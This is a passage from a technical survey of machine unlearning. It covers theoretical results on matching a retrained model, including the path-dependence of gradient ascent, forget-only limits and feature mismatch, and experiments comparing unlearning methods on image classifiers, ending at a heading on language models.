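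They applied this method to MNIST classifiers trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. A penalty on the squared length of the parameters explained only a small part of the gradient, and networks trained with the fitted penalty instead of dropout did not reach the original test performance. This suggests that a developer who used dropout should not expect the fitting network with the shortest parameter vector to behave like a retrained one. The result covers only dropout and one simple penalty, so it does not show that plain gradient descent lacks a usable R.

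The method worked much better for linear regression when training stopped before reaching the best fit. Rudoler and colleagues estimated a penalty that, without early stopping, gave the same weights as the original run. But according to the theory they tested, the exact penalty depends on the training inputs, so a developer who estimated R from the original run on D and used it for unlearning would bring information about D_f back into the target. To avoid this, they would have to derive R from D_r.

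### When the two candidates agree

The two definitions give the same parameters for a linear model with squared loss, provided that training converges and R is the distance from where training started. With logistic loss, they give parameters that point in the same direction if the first definition uses the shortest vector that gives every retained example a margin of at least 1. For ReLU networks of ordinary width, known results do not prove that the two definitions agree, and retraining can reach different solutions from different initial weights.

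Suppose a method finds the shortest fitting network exactly, but a retrained network would be 0.1 away from it. By the Gaussian formula from the strongly convex theory, hiding that distance with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8 to every parameter. Without a bound on the distance, the developer can issue an unlearning certificate for closeness to the shortest network but not to a retrained one.

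## Proofs of what is hard about matching a retrained model

The previous section's formulas for the retrained model all use the retained data, but many practical methods don't. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) calls a method local if its updates use only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent is the simplest example. A local method's running time depends on the size of D_f, not D_r, which matters when a language model is trained on trillions of words.

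Yu and colleagues ask whether a local method can achieve retrain equivalence, meaning that the unlearned model's predictions on a set of test inputs are close, in mean squared difference, to the retrained model's. Their main theorem shows that gradient ascent, if run for long enough, fails for at least one order in which the developer might have trained the original model.

### Two orders of training

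Developers train language models in stages, such as pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training, each with its own data. Yu and colleagues represent this with linear regression in two stages. Each stage takes inputs X and labels y and minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

Here θ_prev is the result of the stage before, and μ > 0 sets the penalty for moving away from it. Training starts from zero. If θ_A is the model after stage A, then training on A and afterwards on B gives

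θ_AB = (X_BᵀX_B + μ_B I)⁻¹(X_Bᵀy_B + μ_B θ_A)

Swapping A and B gives θ_BA. When the data come from continuous distributions, the two models differ with probability one.

For example, let stage A contain only the retained input (1, 0) with label 1, and stage B only the forgotten input (0.6, 0.8) with label 1. Both inputs have length 1, so with μ = 1 each stage corrects half of the current prediction error. Stage A moves the model from zero to (0.5, 0), which predicts 0.3 for the forgotten input. Stage B then adds 0.35 times that input, so θ_AB = (0.71, 0.28). In the opposite order, stage B moves the model to (0.3, 0.4), and stage A then moves it to θ_BA = (0.65, 0.4). Retraining on stage A alone gives (0.5, 0) whichever order the developer used originally.

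One step of gradient ascent on the forgotten example adds 2η(xᵀθ − y)x to the parameters, where η is the step size. If both models take this step, the label y cancels from the difference between them. For k forgotten examples with input matrix X_f and average squared loss, the gap Δ between the two models follows the recursion

Δ_t = (I + (2η/k)X_fᵀX_f) Δ_{t−1}

The part of the gap at right angles to all forgotten inputs never changes, while the rest grows at every step. With a single forgotten input of length 1 and a step size of 0.1, the rest grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, or about 38-fold in 20 steps.

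The table shows the two models' predictions for the forgotten input, for which the retrained model predicts 0.3.

| Ascent steps | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 7 | −0.25 | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| 20 | −12.42 | −10.12 | 2.30 |

The theorem extends this to many forgotten examples and to m random test inputs, where m is at least k. After some number of steps, the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions is at least

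(σ²‖PΔ₀‖²/4m)(1 + ρ)^{2t}

PΔ₀ is the part of the initial gap that lies in the span of the forgotten inputs. The positive number σ measures how strongly the test inputs respond to changes in that span. The rate ρ is an average of the growth rates in the span's directions and is 0.2 in the example.

If two models both predict within 0.1 of the retrained model, their predictions are within 0.2 of each other. After seven steps, the predictions of the two models in the example differ by 0.21, so at most one of them can be within 0.1 of the retrained model. The same argument works for any tolerance, because the difference eventually exceeds twice the tolerance.

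### How much the path-dependence theorem rules out

In the example, both models are within 0.1 of the retrained prediction after four steps, but neither is after seven. The theorem gives a number of steps after which failure is certain, but by then gradient ascent has often pushed both models past the target. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that long runs make models collapse and that practitioners avoid such runs, so they use experiments on language models to test whether the paths separate within the first few steps.

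The order of training also matters before the predictions diverge. Gradient ascent can only move the parameters along the forgotten input (0.6, 0.8). The line in that direction from θ_AB passes through the retrained model (0.5, 0), because the last stage of training moved the parameters along the same line. The line from θ_BA stays at least 0.12 away from the retrained model. In that order, stage B had already reduced the error that stage A corrected, so reaching the retrained model requires a step along the retained input.

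The theorem also requires the two models to disagree on the forgotten inputs, which they do here because the penalty μ keeps both from fitting the data exactly. If both models interpolated D, they would agree on every forgotten input, and the gap would have no part that could grow. By the vanishing-gradient theorem of Block and colleagues, gradient ascent would then fail by leaving both models unchanged instead of by diverging.

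The retrained model is also well defined only once the developer states the order of the retained stages. Suppose that A and B are both retained and the developer must forget a third dataset. Retraining then gives (0.71, 0.28) or (0.65, 0.4), depending on the order of A and B. Yu and colleagues compare both original models with a single retrained one. A developer could instead delete the forgotten stage from each model's own history, which may give two different targets. If it does, a gap between the unlearned models is not in itself a failure. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by keeping the retained stages in a fixed order.

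Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: locality, retrain equivalence and independence from the training history. Their proof covers gradient ascent on a linear model, and the evidence for other local methods is experimental. They exclude methods that use retained data, methods that change the original training to prepare for deletion, and certified methods with stronger access to the model or data.

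### Other methods, with and without retained data

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, give a more general proof that covers not only gradient ascent but every method whose only inputs are the trained model and the forget set. Their proof starts from different datasets that lead to the same model but require different models after the same deletion, whereas Yu and colleagues start from one dataset that leads to two models.

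The maximum-margin classifier gives a simple case. Let all labels be +1. If the training inputs are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), the shortest vector with both margins at least 1 is (1, 1). If they are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), the answer is again (1, 1). When the developer deletes (0.5, 0.5), retraining gives (1, 0) in the first case and (0, 1) in the second. A method that receives only the model (1, 1) and the forgotten input has the same information in both cases, so its output cannot be close to both targets, whatever its step size or stopping rule. The near-orthogonality condition of Melamed and colleagues, under which gradient ascent provably works, excludes such overlapping inputs.

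Radić and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the ε of a definition similar to (ε,δ)-unlearning. They also require the method to leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. Without this requirement, a method that ignored its inputs and always returned the same distribution would satisfy the definition. For maximum-margin classifiers, the two retraining targets can be arbitrarily far apart, so if the method adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size, no finite ε holds for all datasets, even when the developer deletes only one example.

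The difficulty of unlearning without D_r depends on what the model stores. A learner that stored the whole training set in its parameters could support any deletion. Radić and colleagues calculate how much a learner must store if it returns one boundary point as its threshold. Ordinary training on n examples from N possible values keeps about log(N/n) bits about the data. Supporting deletions of up to m examples, where m is at most n/2, takes on the order of m times as much. A developer who wants to unlearn without D_r may therefore have to train a model that memorises more than it otherwise would.

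Access to D_r does not guarantee success either. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that simultaneously lower the average loss on D_r and raise it on D_f. The paper analyses a linear classifier with weights w, the exponential loss e^(−margin) and a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖².

The method can fail even when all examples are identical, with input 1 and label +1. The average loss is then e^(−w) on D, on D_r and on D_f. With λ = 0.01, the original and the retrained model both have a weight of about 3.39, so the original needs no change. In the combined objective, the two averages cancel and only the penalty remains, which is smallest at w = 0. Any step from the original model towards that minimum therefore moves it away from the retrained model.

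Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that similar failures occur for a range of forget-set sizes when forgotten examples resemble retained ones. The original model can lie between the retrained model and the one the combined objective leads to, so stopping early does not help. The problem is the objective rather than the use of retained data, since Luong and Chen's shrink-and-refit procedure also uses D_r and stops at the retrained model in the linearized case.

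### Models that agree now and separate later

An unlearned model that matches every prediction of the retrained model may still not be equivalent to it. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that two networks with identical predictions can predict differently after one update of their last layer.

Write the network as f(x) = Wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute and W holds the weights of the last layer. Take one gradient step on W using the example xᵢ, with step size η. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction. The prediction for another input xⱼ then changes by

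−η gᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(xⱼ)

Two models that make the same predictions have the same gᵢ, so any difference in how they respond comes from the inner products of their features. Let K be the matrix of these inner products for all pairs of inputs in some set, and let Fᵢ⁺ be the list of predictions after a step on example i. If no gᵢ is zero, Proposition 3.1 states that

Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ⁺(retrained) − Fᵢ⁺(unlearned)‖² / (η²‖gᵢ‖²) = ‖K(retrained) − K(unlearned)‖²

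The norm on the right is the sum of squared entries. The two models therefore agree after every such update exactly when their features have the same inner products. Rotating all the feature vectors together preserves these inner products, but changing the vectors' lengths or the angles between them does not.

The two ReLU networks from the previous section illustrate this result. One has input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has (0.5, 0.5) for both neurons. Both networks predict 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose a developer trains the last layer for one step on the input (1, 0) with the new label 0, using the loss ½(f − y)² and a step size of 0.2. The first network then predicts 0.8 for (1, 0) and still predicts 1 for (0, 1). The second predicts 0.9 for both because it represents the two inputs with the same features.

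Definitions that compare only predictions have this weakness. The (ε,δ) definition does not, because two distributions over parameters that are close stay close when the developer applies the same further training to both. However, the proposition does not show that an unlearned model must copy the features of one particular retrained network, because two retraining runs with different random seeds can also learn different features and diverge in the same way. Dolgova and colleagues therefore compare groups of models in their experiments instead of single runs.

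### A deletion that changes what the network learns

Dolgova and colleagues construct a dataset where a developer cannot match the retrained model just by erasing features from the original, because retraining does more than weaken features the original already had. Each input has three entries. The first is a shortcut s that reveals the label y = ±1, since s = cy for a constant c > 0. The other two are numbers whose signs follow an exclusive-or (XOR) rule, so the label depends on whether the signs agree, and neither number is informative by itself.

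Let ε now be the share of the data to be forgotten, and let z₁ and z₂ be independent random signs.

| Data | Label y | Shortcut s | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_r | z₁z₂ | cy | √ε·(z₁, z₂) |
| D_f | −z₁z₂ | cy | √(1−ε)·(z₁, z₂) |

In D_r the product of the pair is εy, and in D_f it is −(1−ε)y. When ε = 0.05, the product is weakly informative in 95% of the examples and strongly misleading in the other 5%. The average of y times the product is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0, so the XOR signal cancels over the full data. However small ε is, deleting D_f removes the cancellation.

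The network has a linear term for the shortcut and two quadratic terms for the pair p:

f = as + ½(uᵀp)² − ½(vᵀp)²

Training uses logistic loss and starts from a = 0 and u = v = (δ, 0). On the full data, the gradients for u and v cancel exactly, so these vectors never move and the two quadratic terms always sum to zero. Only a grows, so the original model relies entirely on the shortcut.

When the model trains on D_r alone, u and v move apart. If G measures training progress, the shortcut's coefficient, a = cG/ε, grows linearly in G, while the XOR product's coefficient, δ² sinh(2G), grows exponentially. Dolgova and colleagues define a feature's strength as its variance over the data. They prove that the ratio of shortcut strength to XOR strength tends to zero as training continues, so retraining produces a model dominated by the XOR feature, which the original model never had.

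Training can take an extremely long time to approach the limit. Suppose c = δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, and let one unit of training time be one step with step size 1. According to the formulas in the proof, the shortcut is still about 900 times as strong as the XOR feature after 1,000 units. The XOR feature catches up only after roughly 10³⁰ units, because the shortcut has made the loss, and therefore the gradients, tiny. If the shortcut is weaker, with c = 0.2, the XOR feature catches up after about 30 units, but the forgotten inputs are then nearly four times as long as the retained ones, so they stand out in the data. The theorem proves that a small deletion can change the final features, but it gives little information about how often this happens in training of ordinary length.

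### Random labels and gradient ascent

Dolgova and colleagues then start unlearning methods from the original model and follow them exactly. Random relabelling trains the network on the forgotten inputs with random labels. The best response to a random label is an output of zero, so the method weakens the shortcut and strengthens the XOR feature until they cancel on D_f. The ratio of shortcut strength to XOR strength falls to

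(1 − ε)/(2ε)

This is 9.5 for ε = 0.05, compared with zero in the limit of retraining, and 49.5 for ε = 0.01. Adding ordinary training on D_r does not change the limit. Both features then grow forever but still cancel on the forgotten inputs.

Whether random relabelling learns too little or too much of the XOR feature depends on how long the retrained model has trained. Compared with the limit of retraining, it learns too little. When c = δ = 1, retraining for 1,000 units gives a ratio of about 900, while the ratio under random relabelling falls past that value to 9.5. Random relabelling run to convergence would therefore learn far more of the XOR feature than that retrained model.

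Gradient ascent behaves differently because it has no balance point. The forgotten examples follow the XOR rule with the wrong sign, so raising their loss pushes the network toward the right sign, and it eventually reaches any ratio that retraining produces. When the original and retrained models have both trained for a long time T, gradient ascent needs a fixed fraction of T to get there. This fraction is always below 1 but approaches 1 if the initial weights δ are small or the shortcut c is strong. Evaluating their formula with ε = 0.05 and c = 1 gives about 31% for δ = 1 and 90% for δ = 0.1.

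Dolgova and colleagues say this is nearly as much optimization as retraining from scratch. That is true of the number of steps at a given step size, but each step of gradient ascent processes only the forget set. If every step uses its whole dataset, taking 90% of the steps on 5% of the data requires about 5% as much computation as retraining on the other 95%. Gradient ascent could therefore still take much less computation than retraining, if the developer knew when to stop.

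### Forgetting as more than removal

In the linear models of Block and colleagues, forgetting only requires removing the component z from θ*. The XOR network shows that this does not hold for nonlinear models. The coefficient of the XOR product is u₁u₂ − v₁v₂, which is zero in the original model because u₂ and v₂ are both zero. Pruning neurons or shrinking existing weights leaves the coefficient at zero, so these methods can never produce the retrained model.

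To match retraining, a method may have to learn a new feature. Gradient ascent can learn the XOR rule without D_r only because the forgotten examples contain the same rule in reverse. If only the retained data contained the new feature, a local method would have nothing to learn it from.

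## Experiments on small networks and image classifiers

The proofs so far cover linear models, two-layer networks and specially constructed data. To test unlearning methods on other networks, researchers need a way to recognise the correct unlearned model. One option is to design a task where they know in advance how that model behaves. Block and colleagues designed three such tasks and used them to compare existing methods with MinNorm-OG, their algorithm for approaching the shortest parameter vector that fits D_r.

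### Tasks with a known answer

In the first task, a shallow network learns to predict y from x for x between −15 and 15. The retained points lie on the curve y = sin x, and the forgotten points all have the false label 1.5. The original network fits both, so its curve departs from sin x near the forgotten points. The score after unlearning is the largest gap between the network's output and sin x on this interval. The table gives medians over 20 trials. An epoch is one pass through the data.

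| Method | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on D_f | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| Gradient descent on D_r | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| NegGrad+ (both combined) | 3.70 | 1.81 | 2.29 |
| Ridge regression | 3.38 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

Gradient ascent gets worse the longer it runs because, as in the earlier linear examples, nothing stops it at the right answer. Gradient descent on D_r starts from a network that already fits the retained points, so the gradients are small and the curve stays near the false points for a long time.

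Ridge regression minimizes the loss on D_r plus a penalty on the squared length of the parameter vector, so it has nearly the same target as MinNorm-OG. The difference between their scores is therefore evidence about how fast the two algorithms reach it, and doesn't show that the target is right.

Even the best scores are modest. A network that outputs zero everywhere would score 1, since the sine stays between −1 and 1. MinNorm-OG is slightly worse than that after 100 epochs and slightly better after 1,000. The measure is harsh, because a large error at one point gives a bad score even if the network follows the sine almost everywhere else. But the results include no score for a retrained network, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from the false points.

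The second task uses red, green and gray copies of images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The original model learns to predict both content and colour. The retain set contains only gray images, so a model trained on it alone would predict the content of gray images and label every image gray. Block and colleagues measured accuracy on gray test images and the mean squared difference between 1 and the predicted probability of gray. They ran each method with many settings and kept those that no other setting beat on both measures. MinNorm-OG did better than every other method on both datasets, though all methods lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. Methods that mainly descend the loss on the retain set often produced models close to the original.

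The third task, representation collapse, uses coloured images of the digits 0 and 1. In the retain set, each digit has its own colour. The forget set has the same digits with the colours swapped, so colour doesn't predict the digit in the full data and the original model has to use shape. A model trained on the retain set alone uses colour, which is easier to learn. The score is the share of training images for which the unlearned model gives the digit that matches the colour. Block and colleagues also limited how much of the retain set each method could use.

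| Method | 1% of D_r, 5 epochs | 1% of D_r, 10 epochs | 10% of D_r, 5 epochs | 10% of D_r, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gradient descent | 60% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| Ridge regression | 73% | 75% | 73% | 92% |
| SCRUB | 80% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| NegGrad+ | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| MinNorm-OG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SCRUB trains the network to match the original model's outputs on D_r and to diverge from them on D_f. After ten epochs, SCRUB and NegGrad+ do as well as MinNorm-OG, so MinNorm-OG's advantage in this task is speed. Using ten times as much retained data makes little difference to most methods.

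These figures are medians of five trials. In individual trials, the network tends either to switch to using colour or to go back to using shape. With 10% of the data and five epochs, the middle three MinNorm-OG runs ranged from 85% to 100%.

Gradient ascent scores 50%, which is what a network gets if it uses only the shape. Such a network gets this score whether it labels every digit correctly or every digit incorrectly, because a network that is always wrong matches the colour on exactly the images with swapped colours. Raising the loss on D_f may therefore have reversed the network's answers without teaching it anything about colour.

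### How the design of these tasks affects the results

In all three tasks, the correct model is also the simplest one that fits D_r, or close to it. A smooth curve through points on a sine is nearly a sine, "always gray" is the simplest rule for colour, and colour is easier to use than shape. This favours an algorithm that looks for short parameter vectors. The tasks don't test cases where the simplest model differs from the retrained one, such as the earlier fine-tuning example, in which the shortest vector lost something the base model had learned. A fairer test would include a task where the retrained model keeps something complicated that D_r neither requires nor contradicts.

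None of the tasks measures leakage directly either. In the colour task, a developer could take the original model and add a large constant to its output for gray. The model would then call every image gray and recognise the content as well as before, so it would score almost perfectly. But its inner layers would still distinguish red from green, and anyone with access to the parameters could undo the change by subtracting the constant.

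Gradient ascent's failures here are compatible with the proof by Melamed and colleagues that it can succeed. The proof covers one carefully sized step on nearly orthogonal inputs, while Block and colleagues ran gradient ascent for many steps on data without that property. Melamed and colleagues also show that the unlearned network still classifies new points correctly when the data form two clusters, so the step does little damage. But the original network also classifies those points correctly, so this result isn't evidence of forgetting.

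### How network width changes unlearning

The problem of choosing among models that fit the data arises only when a network is large enough to fit it. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, tested how unlearning changes as a network crosses that threshold. They varied the width of three image classifiers from 1% to 100% of the standard number of channels per layer, and called a network overparameterized once it classified every training image correctly. ResNet-18 reached this point on CIFAR-10 at 20% of the standard width, with 12 to 102 channels per layer instead of 64 to 512. Across all the architectures and datasets, the threshold was between 7% and 40%, so the standard versions of these networks are well above it.

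The experiments covered two goals. For privacy, the error rate on forgotten images should equal that on new images from the same classes. For bias removal, the error rate on forgotten images should be as high as possible. In both cases, the network should still classify other images well. Each method was tuned separately for each width and goal, since settings that suit a wide network can ruin a narrow one.

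With 200 forgotten CIFAR-10 images, wide networks generally gave the best combination of low test error and success at the chosen goal. Some narrow networks also did well on privacy, but mainly because, even before unlearning, they had not fitted the forgotten images much better than new ones.

The vanishing-gradient theorem does not apply here because Alon and Dar trained with cross-entropy, the multiclass version of logistic loss. They also searched over learning rates and, for the methods that use D_f, kept the epoch with the best validation score, which makes small gradients less of an obstacle.

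One of the three methods never uses D_f. It continues training on D_r with a penalty on the sum of the parameters' absolute values, so it resembles the simplest-model definition with that sum as R. This method failed at bias removal, especially in wide networks, which had memorised the forgotten labels. But retraining would probably fail too if the forgotten images have correct labels, because a retrained classifier would still recognise most of them. The result therefore counts against the method only if the developer wants the network to get the forgotten examples wrong.

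A high error rate on the forgotten images can also reveal them. If an unlearned classifier misclassifies 90% of the forgotten cats and 8% of other cats, someone with a collection of cat photographs could guess which ones the developer had removed.

Equal error rates do not rule out leakage either. If the error rate on new images is 8%, a network that misclassifies any 16 of the 200 forgotten images meets the privacy goal exactly, even if it is unusually confident about the other 184. Alon and Dar also tried a membership inference attack, which uses the loss on each image to guess whether the network was trained on it. For wide networks, the attack's accuracy after unlearning was close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is better evidence of privacy than equal error rates, but a stronger attack might still succeed.

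To find out why width helps, Alon and Dar compared the networks' predictions before and after unlearning at 5,625 points on each of 300 planes in the space of possible images. Each plane passed through one forgotten and two retained images. Wide networks could change their predictions near a forgotten image and leave most other predictions alone. Narrow networks made fewer changes near the forgotten images and more elsewhere. Developers want this local editing when the goal is to remove bias. For privacy, Alon and Dar compared the unlearned network with a retrained one of the same width, since retraining may hardly change the predictions near a forgotten image.

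### Why one retrained model is a poor yardstick

In most experiments, the correct unlearned model isn't known in advance, so researchers retrain on D_r and compare the unlearned model with the retrained one. But retraining with a different random seed gives a different model, and the unlearned model also depends on the original model it was made from. A comparison between one unlearned network and one retrained network can therefore come out well or badly by chance.

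Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, measured how much of the variation comes from each source. They trained ResNet-18 with 75 different seeds for each dataset and ran each unlearning method ten times on every trained network. They then split the variance of a score, such as accuracy on the forgotten class, into two parts. One part, σ²_train, comes from differences between the original models, and the other, σ²_unlearn, comes from randomness in the unlearning step. If an experimenter trains I models and unlearns each one J times, the variance of the average score is

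(1/I)(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J)

Increasing J reduces only the second term. Many papers nevertheless use one trained model and repeat only the unlearning.

UNSIR is a method that first damages the network's knowledge of the forgotten class and then repairs the rest. When it had to forget a whole class, the variance of its accuracy on that class averaged 38.6 squared percentage points between original models and 22.9 between unlearning runs from the same model. The mean accuracy over ten unlearning runs from a single original model would therefore have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, and even unlimited runs would only lower this to 6.2. Ten original models with one run each would lower it to 2.5. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that a 95% confidence interval two points wide would take an average of 184 trained models, with about three unlearning runs for each.

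The problem is worse for deterministic methods, which always return the same network from the same original. One such method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), shrinks parameters that matter more for D_f than for D_r. Repeating SSD on one original model shows no variation, but across original models, the unlearned networks' accuracy on a forgotten class had a standard deviation of about 21 points.

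That figure comes from a corrected version of the method. SSD should square each example's gradient before averaging, but the published code averaged the gradients in a batch before squaring, so two gradients of 1 and −1 would give an importance of 0 instead of 1. Lanyon and colleagues fixed this without retuning the method's settings, so some of the instability may come from settings that don't suit the corrected version. With the original code, the standard deviation was only about a third of a point.

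The unlearning step can cause more variation than the original model's seed. When the task was to forget a subclass, random relabelling had a variance of 43.4 from the unlearning step and 7.2 from training. Lanyon and colleagues also found that the accuracy of retrained models usually varied less than that of models unlearned from different originals. So for accuracy, using only one original model is often a bigger mistake than using only one retrained model.

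*SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) reported the gap between unlearned and retrained models over ten seeds, using 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities. In one test the models had to forget a random 0.1% of the training images. ResNet-18 fine-tuned on D_r had an average accuracy on these images only 2.8 points above that of the retrained models, but the standard deviation was 24.3 points, so individual runs were often far above or below retraining. Random relabelling with the same network was 48.9 points below retraining on average, with a standard deviation of 34.0. SSD with a vision transformer, another kind of image classifier, was 55.0 points below on average, with a standard deviation of 38.0.

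Some of this spread comes from the test. The forget set has at most 18 images, so one image changes the accuracy by more than five points, and each seed draws a different forget set. Andreou and colleagues say that their figures combine these effects with the randomness of training and unlearning, and they do not use the figures to rank the methods.

They also measured the distance between the parameters of the unlearned and retrained networks, but this was no better a measure of forgetting. When ResNet-18 was made to forget all the photographs of one person, the average distance was between 31.5 and 32.3 for all six methods. Yet the unlearned models' accuracy on those photographs ranged from equal to the retrained model's to 89 points above it. Two training runs can probably end so far apart that the distance to any one retrained network indicates little about forgetting. A membership attack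 didn't distinguish the methods either, since its average results were within 0.05 of those for retrained models in every case. Andreou and colleagues suggest that the attack may have been too weak.

### Comparing sets of models by their features

Dolgova and colleagues relied less on single runs by comparing sets of 20 networks. They also looked inside the networks, because accuracy depends only on the final predictions. For their main experiments, they took ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, already trained on a large collection of general images, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups. The forget set contained one class from each group, or 20% of the data.

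To find a network's features, they show it a fixed set of images and record the outputs of its second-to-last layer. Principal component analysis then finds the combinations of these outputs that vary most across the images. Each combination has a response pattern, with one number per image, and a strength, which measures how much it varies. They keep the 75 strongest combinations in each ViT-Tiny network and group similar response patterns from different networks. Each group counts as one feature, so networks with quite different parameters can share a feature.

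They then check how many features of a reference set also occur in a second set. For feature t of the reference set, let ρ_t be its highest correlation with any pattern in the second set, and let γ be the correlation that counts as a full match. The penalty for a poor match is

d_t = √(1 − min(1, ρ_t/γ)²)

If w_t is the feature's strength, the total discrepancy is

D_feat = √(Σ w_t² d_t²) / √(Σ w_t²)

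The discrepancy is 0 when every reference feature has a match and 1 when none has even a partial match. With two reference features of strengths 3 and 1, it is 0.27 if the second set matches the strong feature fully and the weak one at half the required correlation, and 0.82 if it matches the weak feature fully and the strong one at half.

When the retrained networks are the reference, the measure counts missing features, which retraining produces but unlearning does not. When the unlearned networks are the reference, it counts extraneous features, which retraining would not have produced. Dolgova and colleagues also combine the two into one score.

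This comparison is lenient because a feature counts as matched if just one of the 20 networks in the second set has it, and differences in the strength of a matched feature don't matter. A low discrepancy therefore doesn't guarantee that each unlearned network has the right features in the right proportions.

### How eight methods compare with retraining

The retrained network lost some of the original's features and gained others to about the same extent. The need to learn new features, which Dolgova and colleagues had proved for a constructed dataset, therefore also appears in an ordinary image classifier.

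Seven of the eight unlearning methods did well by the usual standards, reducing accuracy on the forgotten classes to below 3% (compared with 0% for retraining) and keeping accuracy on D_r above 93%. But none produced features on the forgotten images that were close to those of the retrained networks. Some methods barely changed the original network's features, while others changed them a lot without bringing them closer to the retrained ones. Representation Unlearning, which modifies the inner layers directly, had the accuracies closest to those of retraining, but its features were the furthest from the retrained ones. For NegGrad+, most of the mismatch came from missing features, which suggests that it had suppressed too much.

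The exception was influence unlearning, which is related to the Newton step from the strongly convex theory. It left accuracy on the forgotten classes at 100%, so it had hardly changed the model.

Dolgova and colleagues then tested whether the differences in features matter when someone trains the network further. They replaced the last layer, froze the others, and trained the new layer on Flowers-102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. The table compares the results with the usual measure of forgetting.

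| Model | Accuracy on forgotten classes | Missing features on flower images | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 0 | 90.29% |
| Original | about 100% | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation Unlearning | 2.8% | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| LTD | 0.0% | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuning on D_r | 0.3% | 0.139 | 79.62% |
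| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| AMUN | 2.1% | 0.151 | 78.00% |
| Random relabelling | 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Networks with more missing features mostly did worse on flowers. NegGrad+ was an exception, as it was missing slightly more features than SalUn and fine-tuning but beat both by at least four points. Some methods also did serious damage that the usual measures would not reveal. For example, random relabelling lowered the score by about 15 points on a task unrelated to the deletion request.

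The original model, which has forgotten nothing, has a lower missing-feature score than any of the eight methods, and on flowers its score is within a point of the retrained network's. It still has nearly all the features that a retrained network would use for this task, probably in part because both began from the same pretrained network. A low missing-feature score therefore shows only that unlearning has not removed too much. To check that it has removed enough, a developer also has to look for extraneous features or test directly for traces of the forgotten data.

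Accuracy on the forgotten classes has the opposite weakness. Dolgova and colleagues took the networks from influence unlearning, which still classified all the forgotten images correctly, and trained a new last layer on D_r alone, leaving the inner layers unchanged. The networks' accuracy on the forgotten classes fell from 100% to 0%, because the new last layer was trained without any examples of those classes. Accuracy on D_r was 100% and test accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 100% and 70.8% for retraining.

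Dolgova and colleagues also tested what such networks still contain by training a new last layer on D_r together with half of the forgotten examples, then measuring accuracy on all of D_f. If the inner layers still have features suited to the forgotten classes, the network should relearn those classes more easily than a retrained network does. Among the methods that had changed the network substantially, those with a larger combined mismatch in features differed more from retraining after this partial relearning. Some networks relearned the forgotten classes better than the retrained network did, and others worse. The original model and influence unlearning formed a separate group outside this trend, which Dolgova and colleagues attribute to features that make the forgotten classes easy to recover.

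The broad pattern also held for another architecture, ResNet-56, for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and for smaller forget sets.

### Repairing the mismatched features

A method that damages a network may cause both missing features and poor accuracy, so a correlation between the two doesn't prove that one causes the other. Dolgova and colleagues therefore changed the features directly, adding those that the retrained networks had and the unlearned ones lacked, and removing those that the retrained networks did not have. They trained a new last layer after each change. They did this at four levels, correcting more of the mismatch each time.

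For SalUn, which updates only selected parameters, adding the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a second dataset of cat and dog breeds. Adding random features did not have the same effect, which is good evidence that accuracy fell because those particular features were missing.

The evidence is less clear for partial relearning. Correcting both kinds of mismatch brought SalUn much closer to the retrained networks, but removing the extraneous features and adding random ones also brought it closer, to a lesser extent. Part of the improvement therefore came from the removal alone, or from a more general effect of changing the representation. The correction also requires a set of retrained networks to supply the missing features and identify the extraneous ones, so a developer can use it to diagnose an unlearning method but not to avoid retraining.

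## Experiments on fine-tuned language models

Researchers do not repeat the pretraining in experiments on language models. Luong and Chen, for example, use the base model θ_b fine-tuned on D_r alone as the retrained model, so the target keeps everything θ_b learned in pretraining.

A useful reference model is hard to train without a base model, because a network trained from random weights on a few thousand question-and-answer pairs would barely produce English. But a developer may have several earlier copies of the model to choose from, such as one from before instruction tuning and one from after it, and each gives a different target for unlearning.

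### How much the starting point matters

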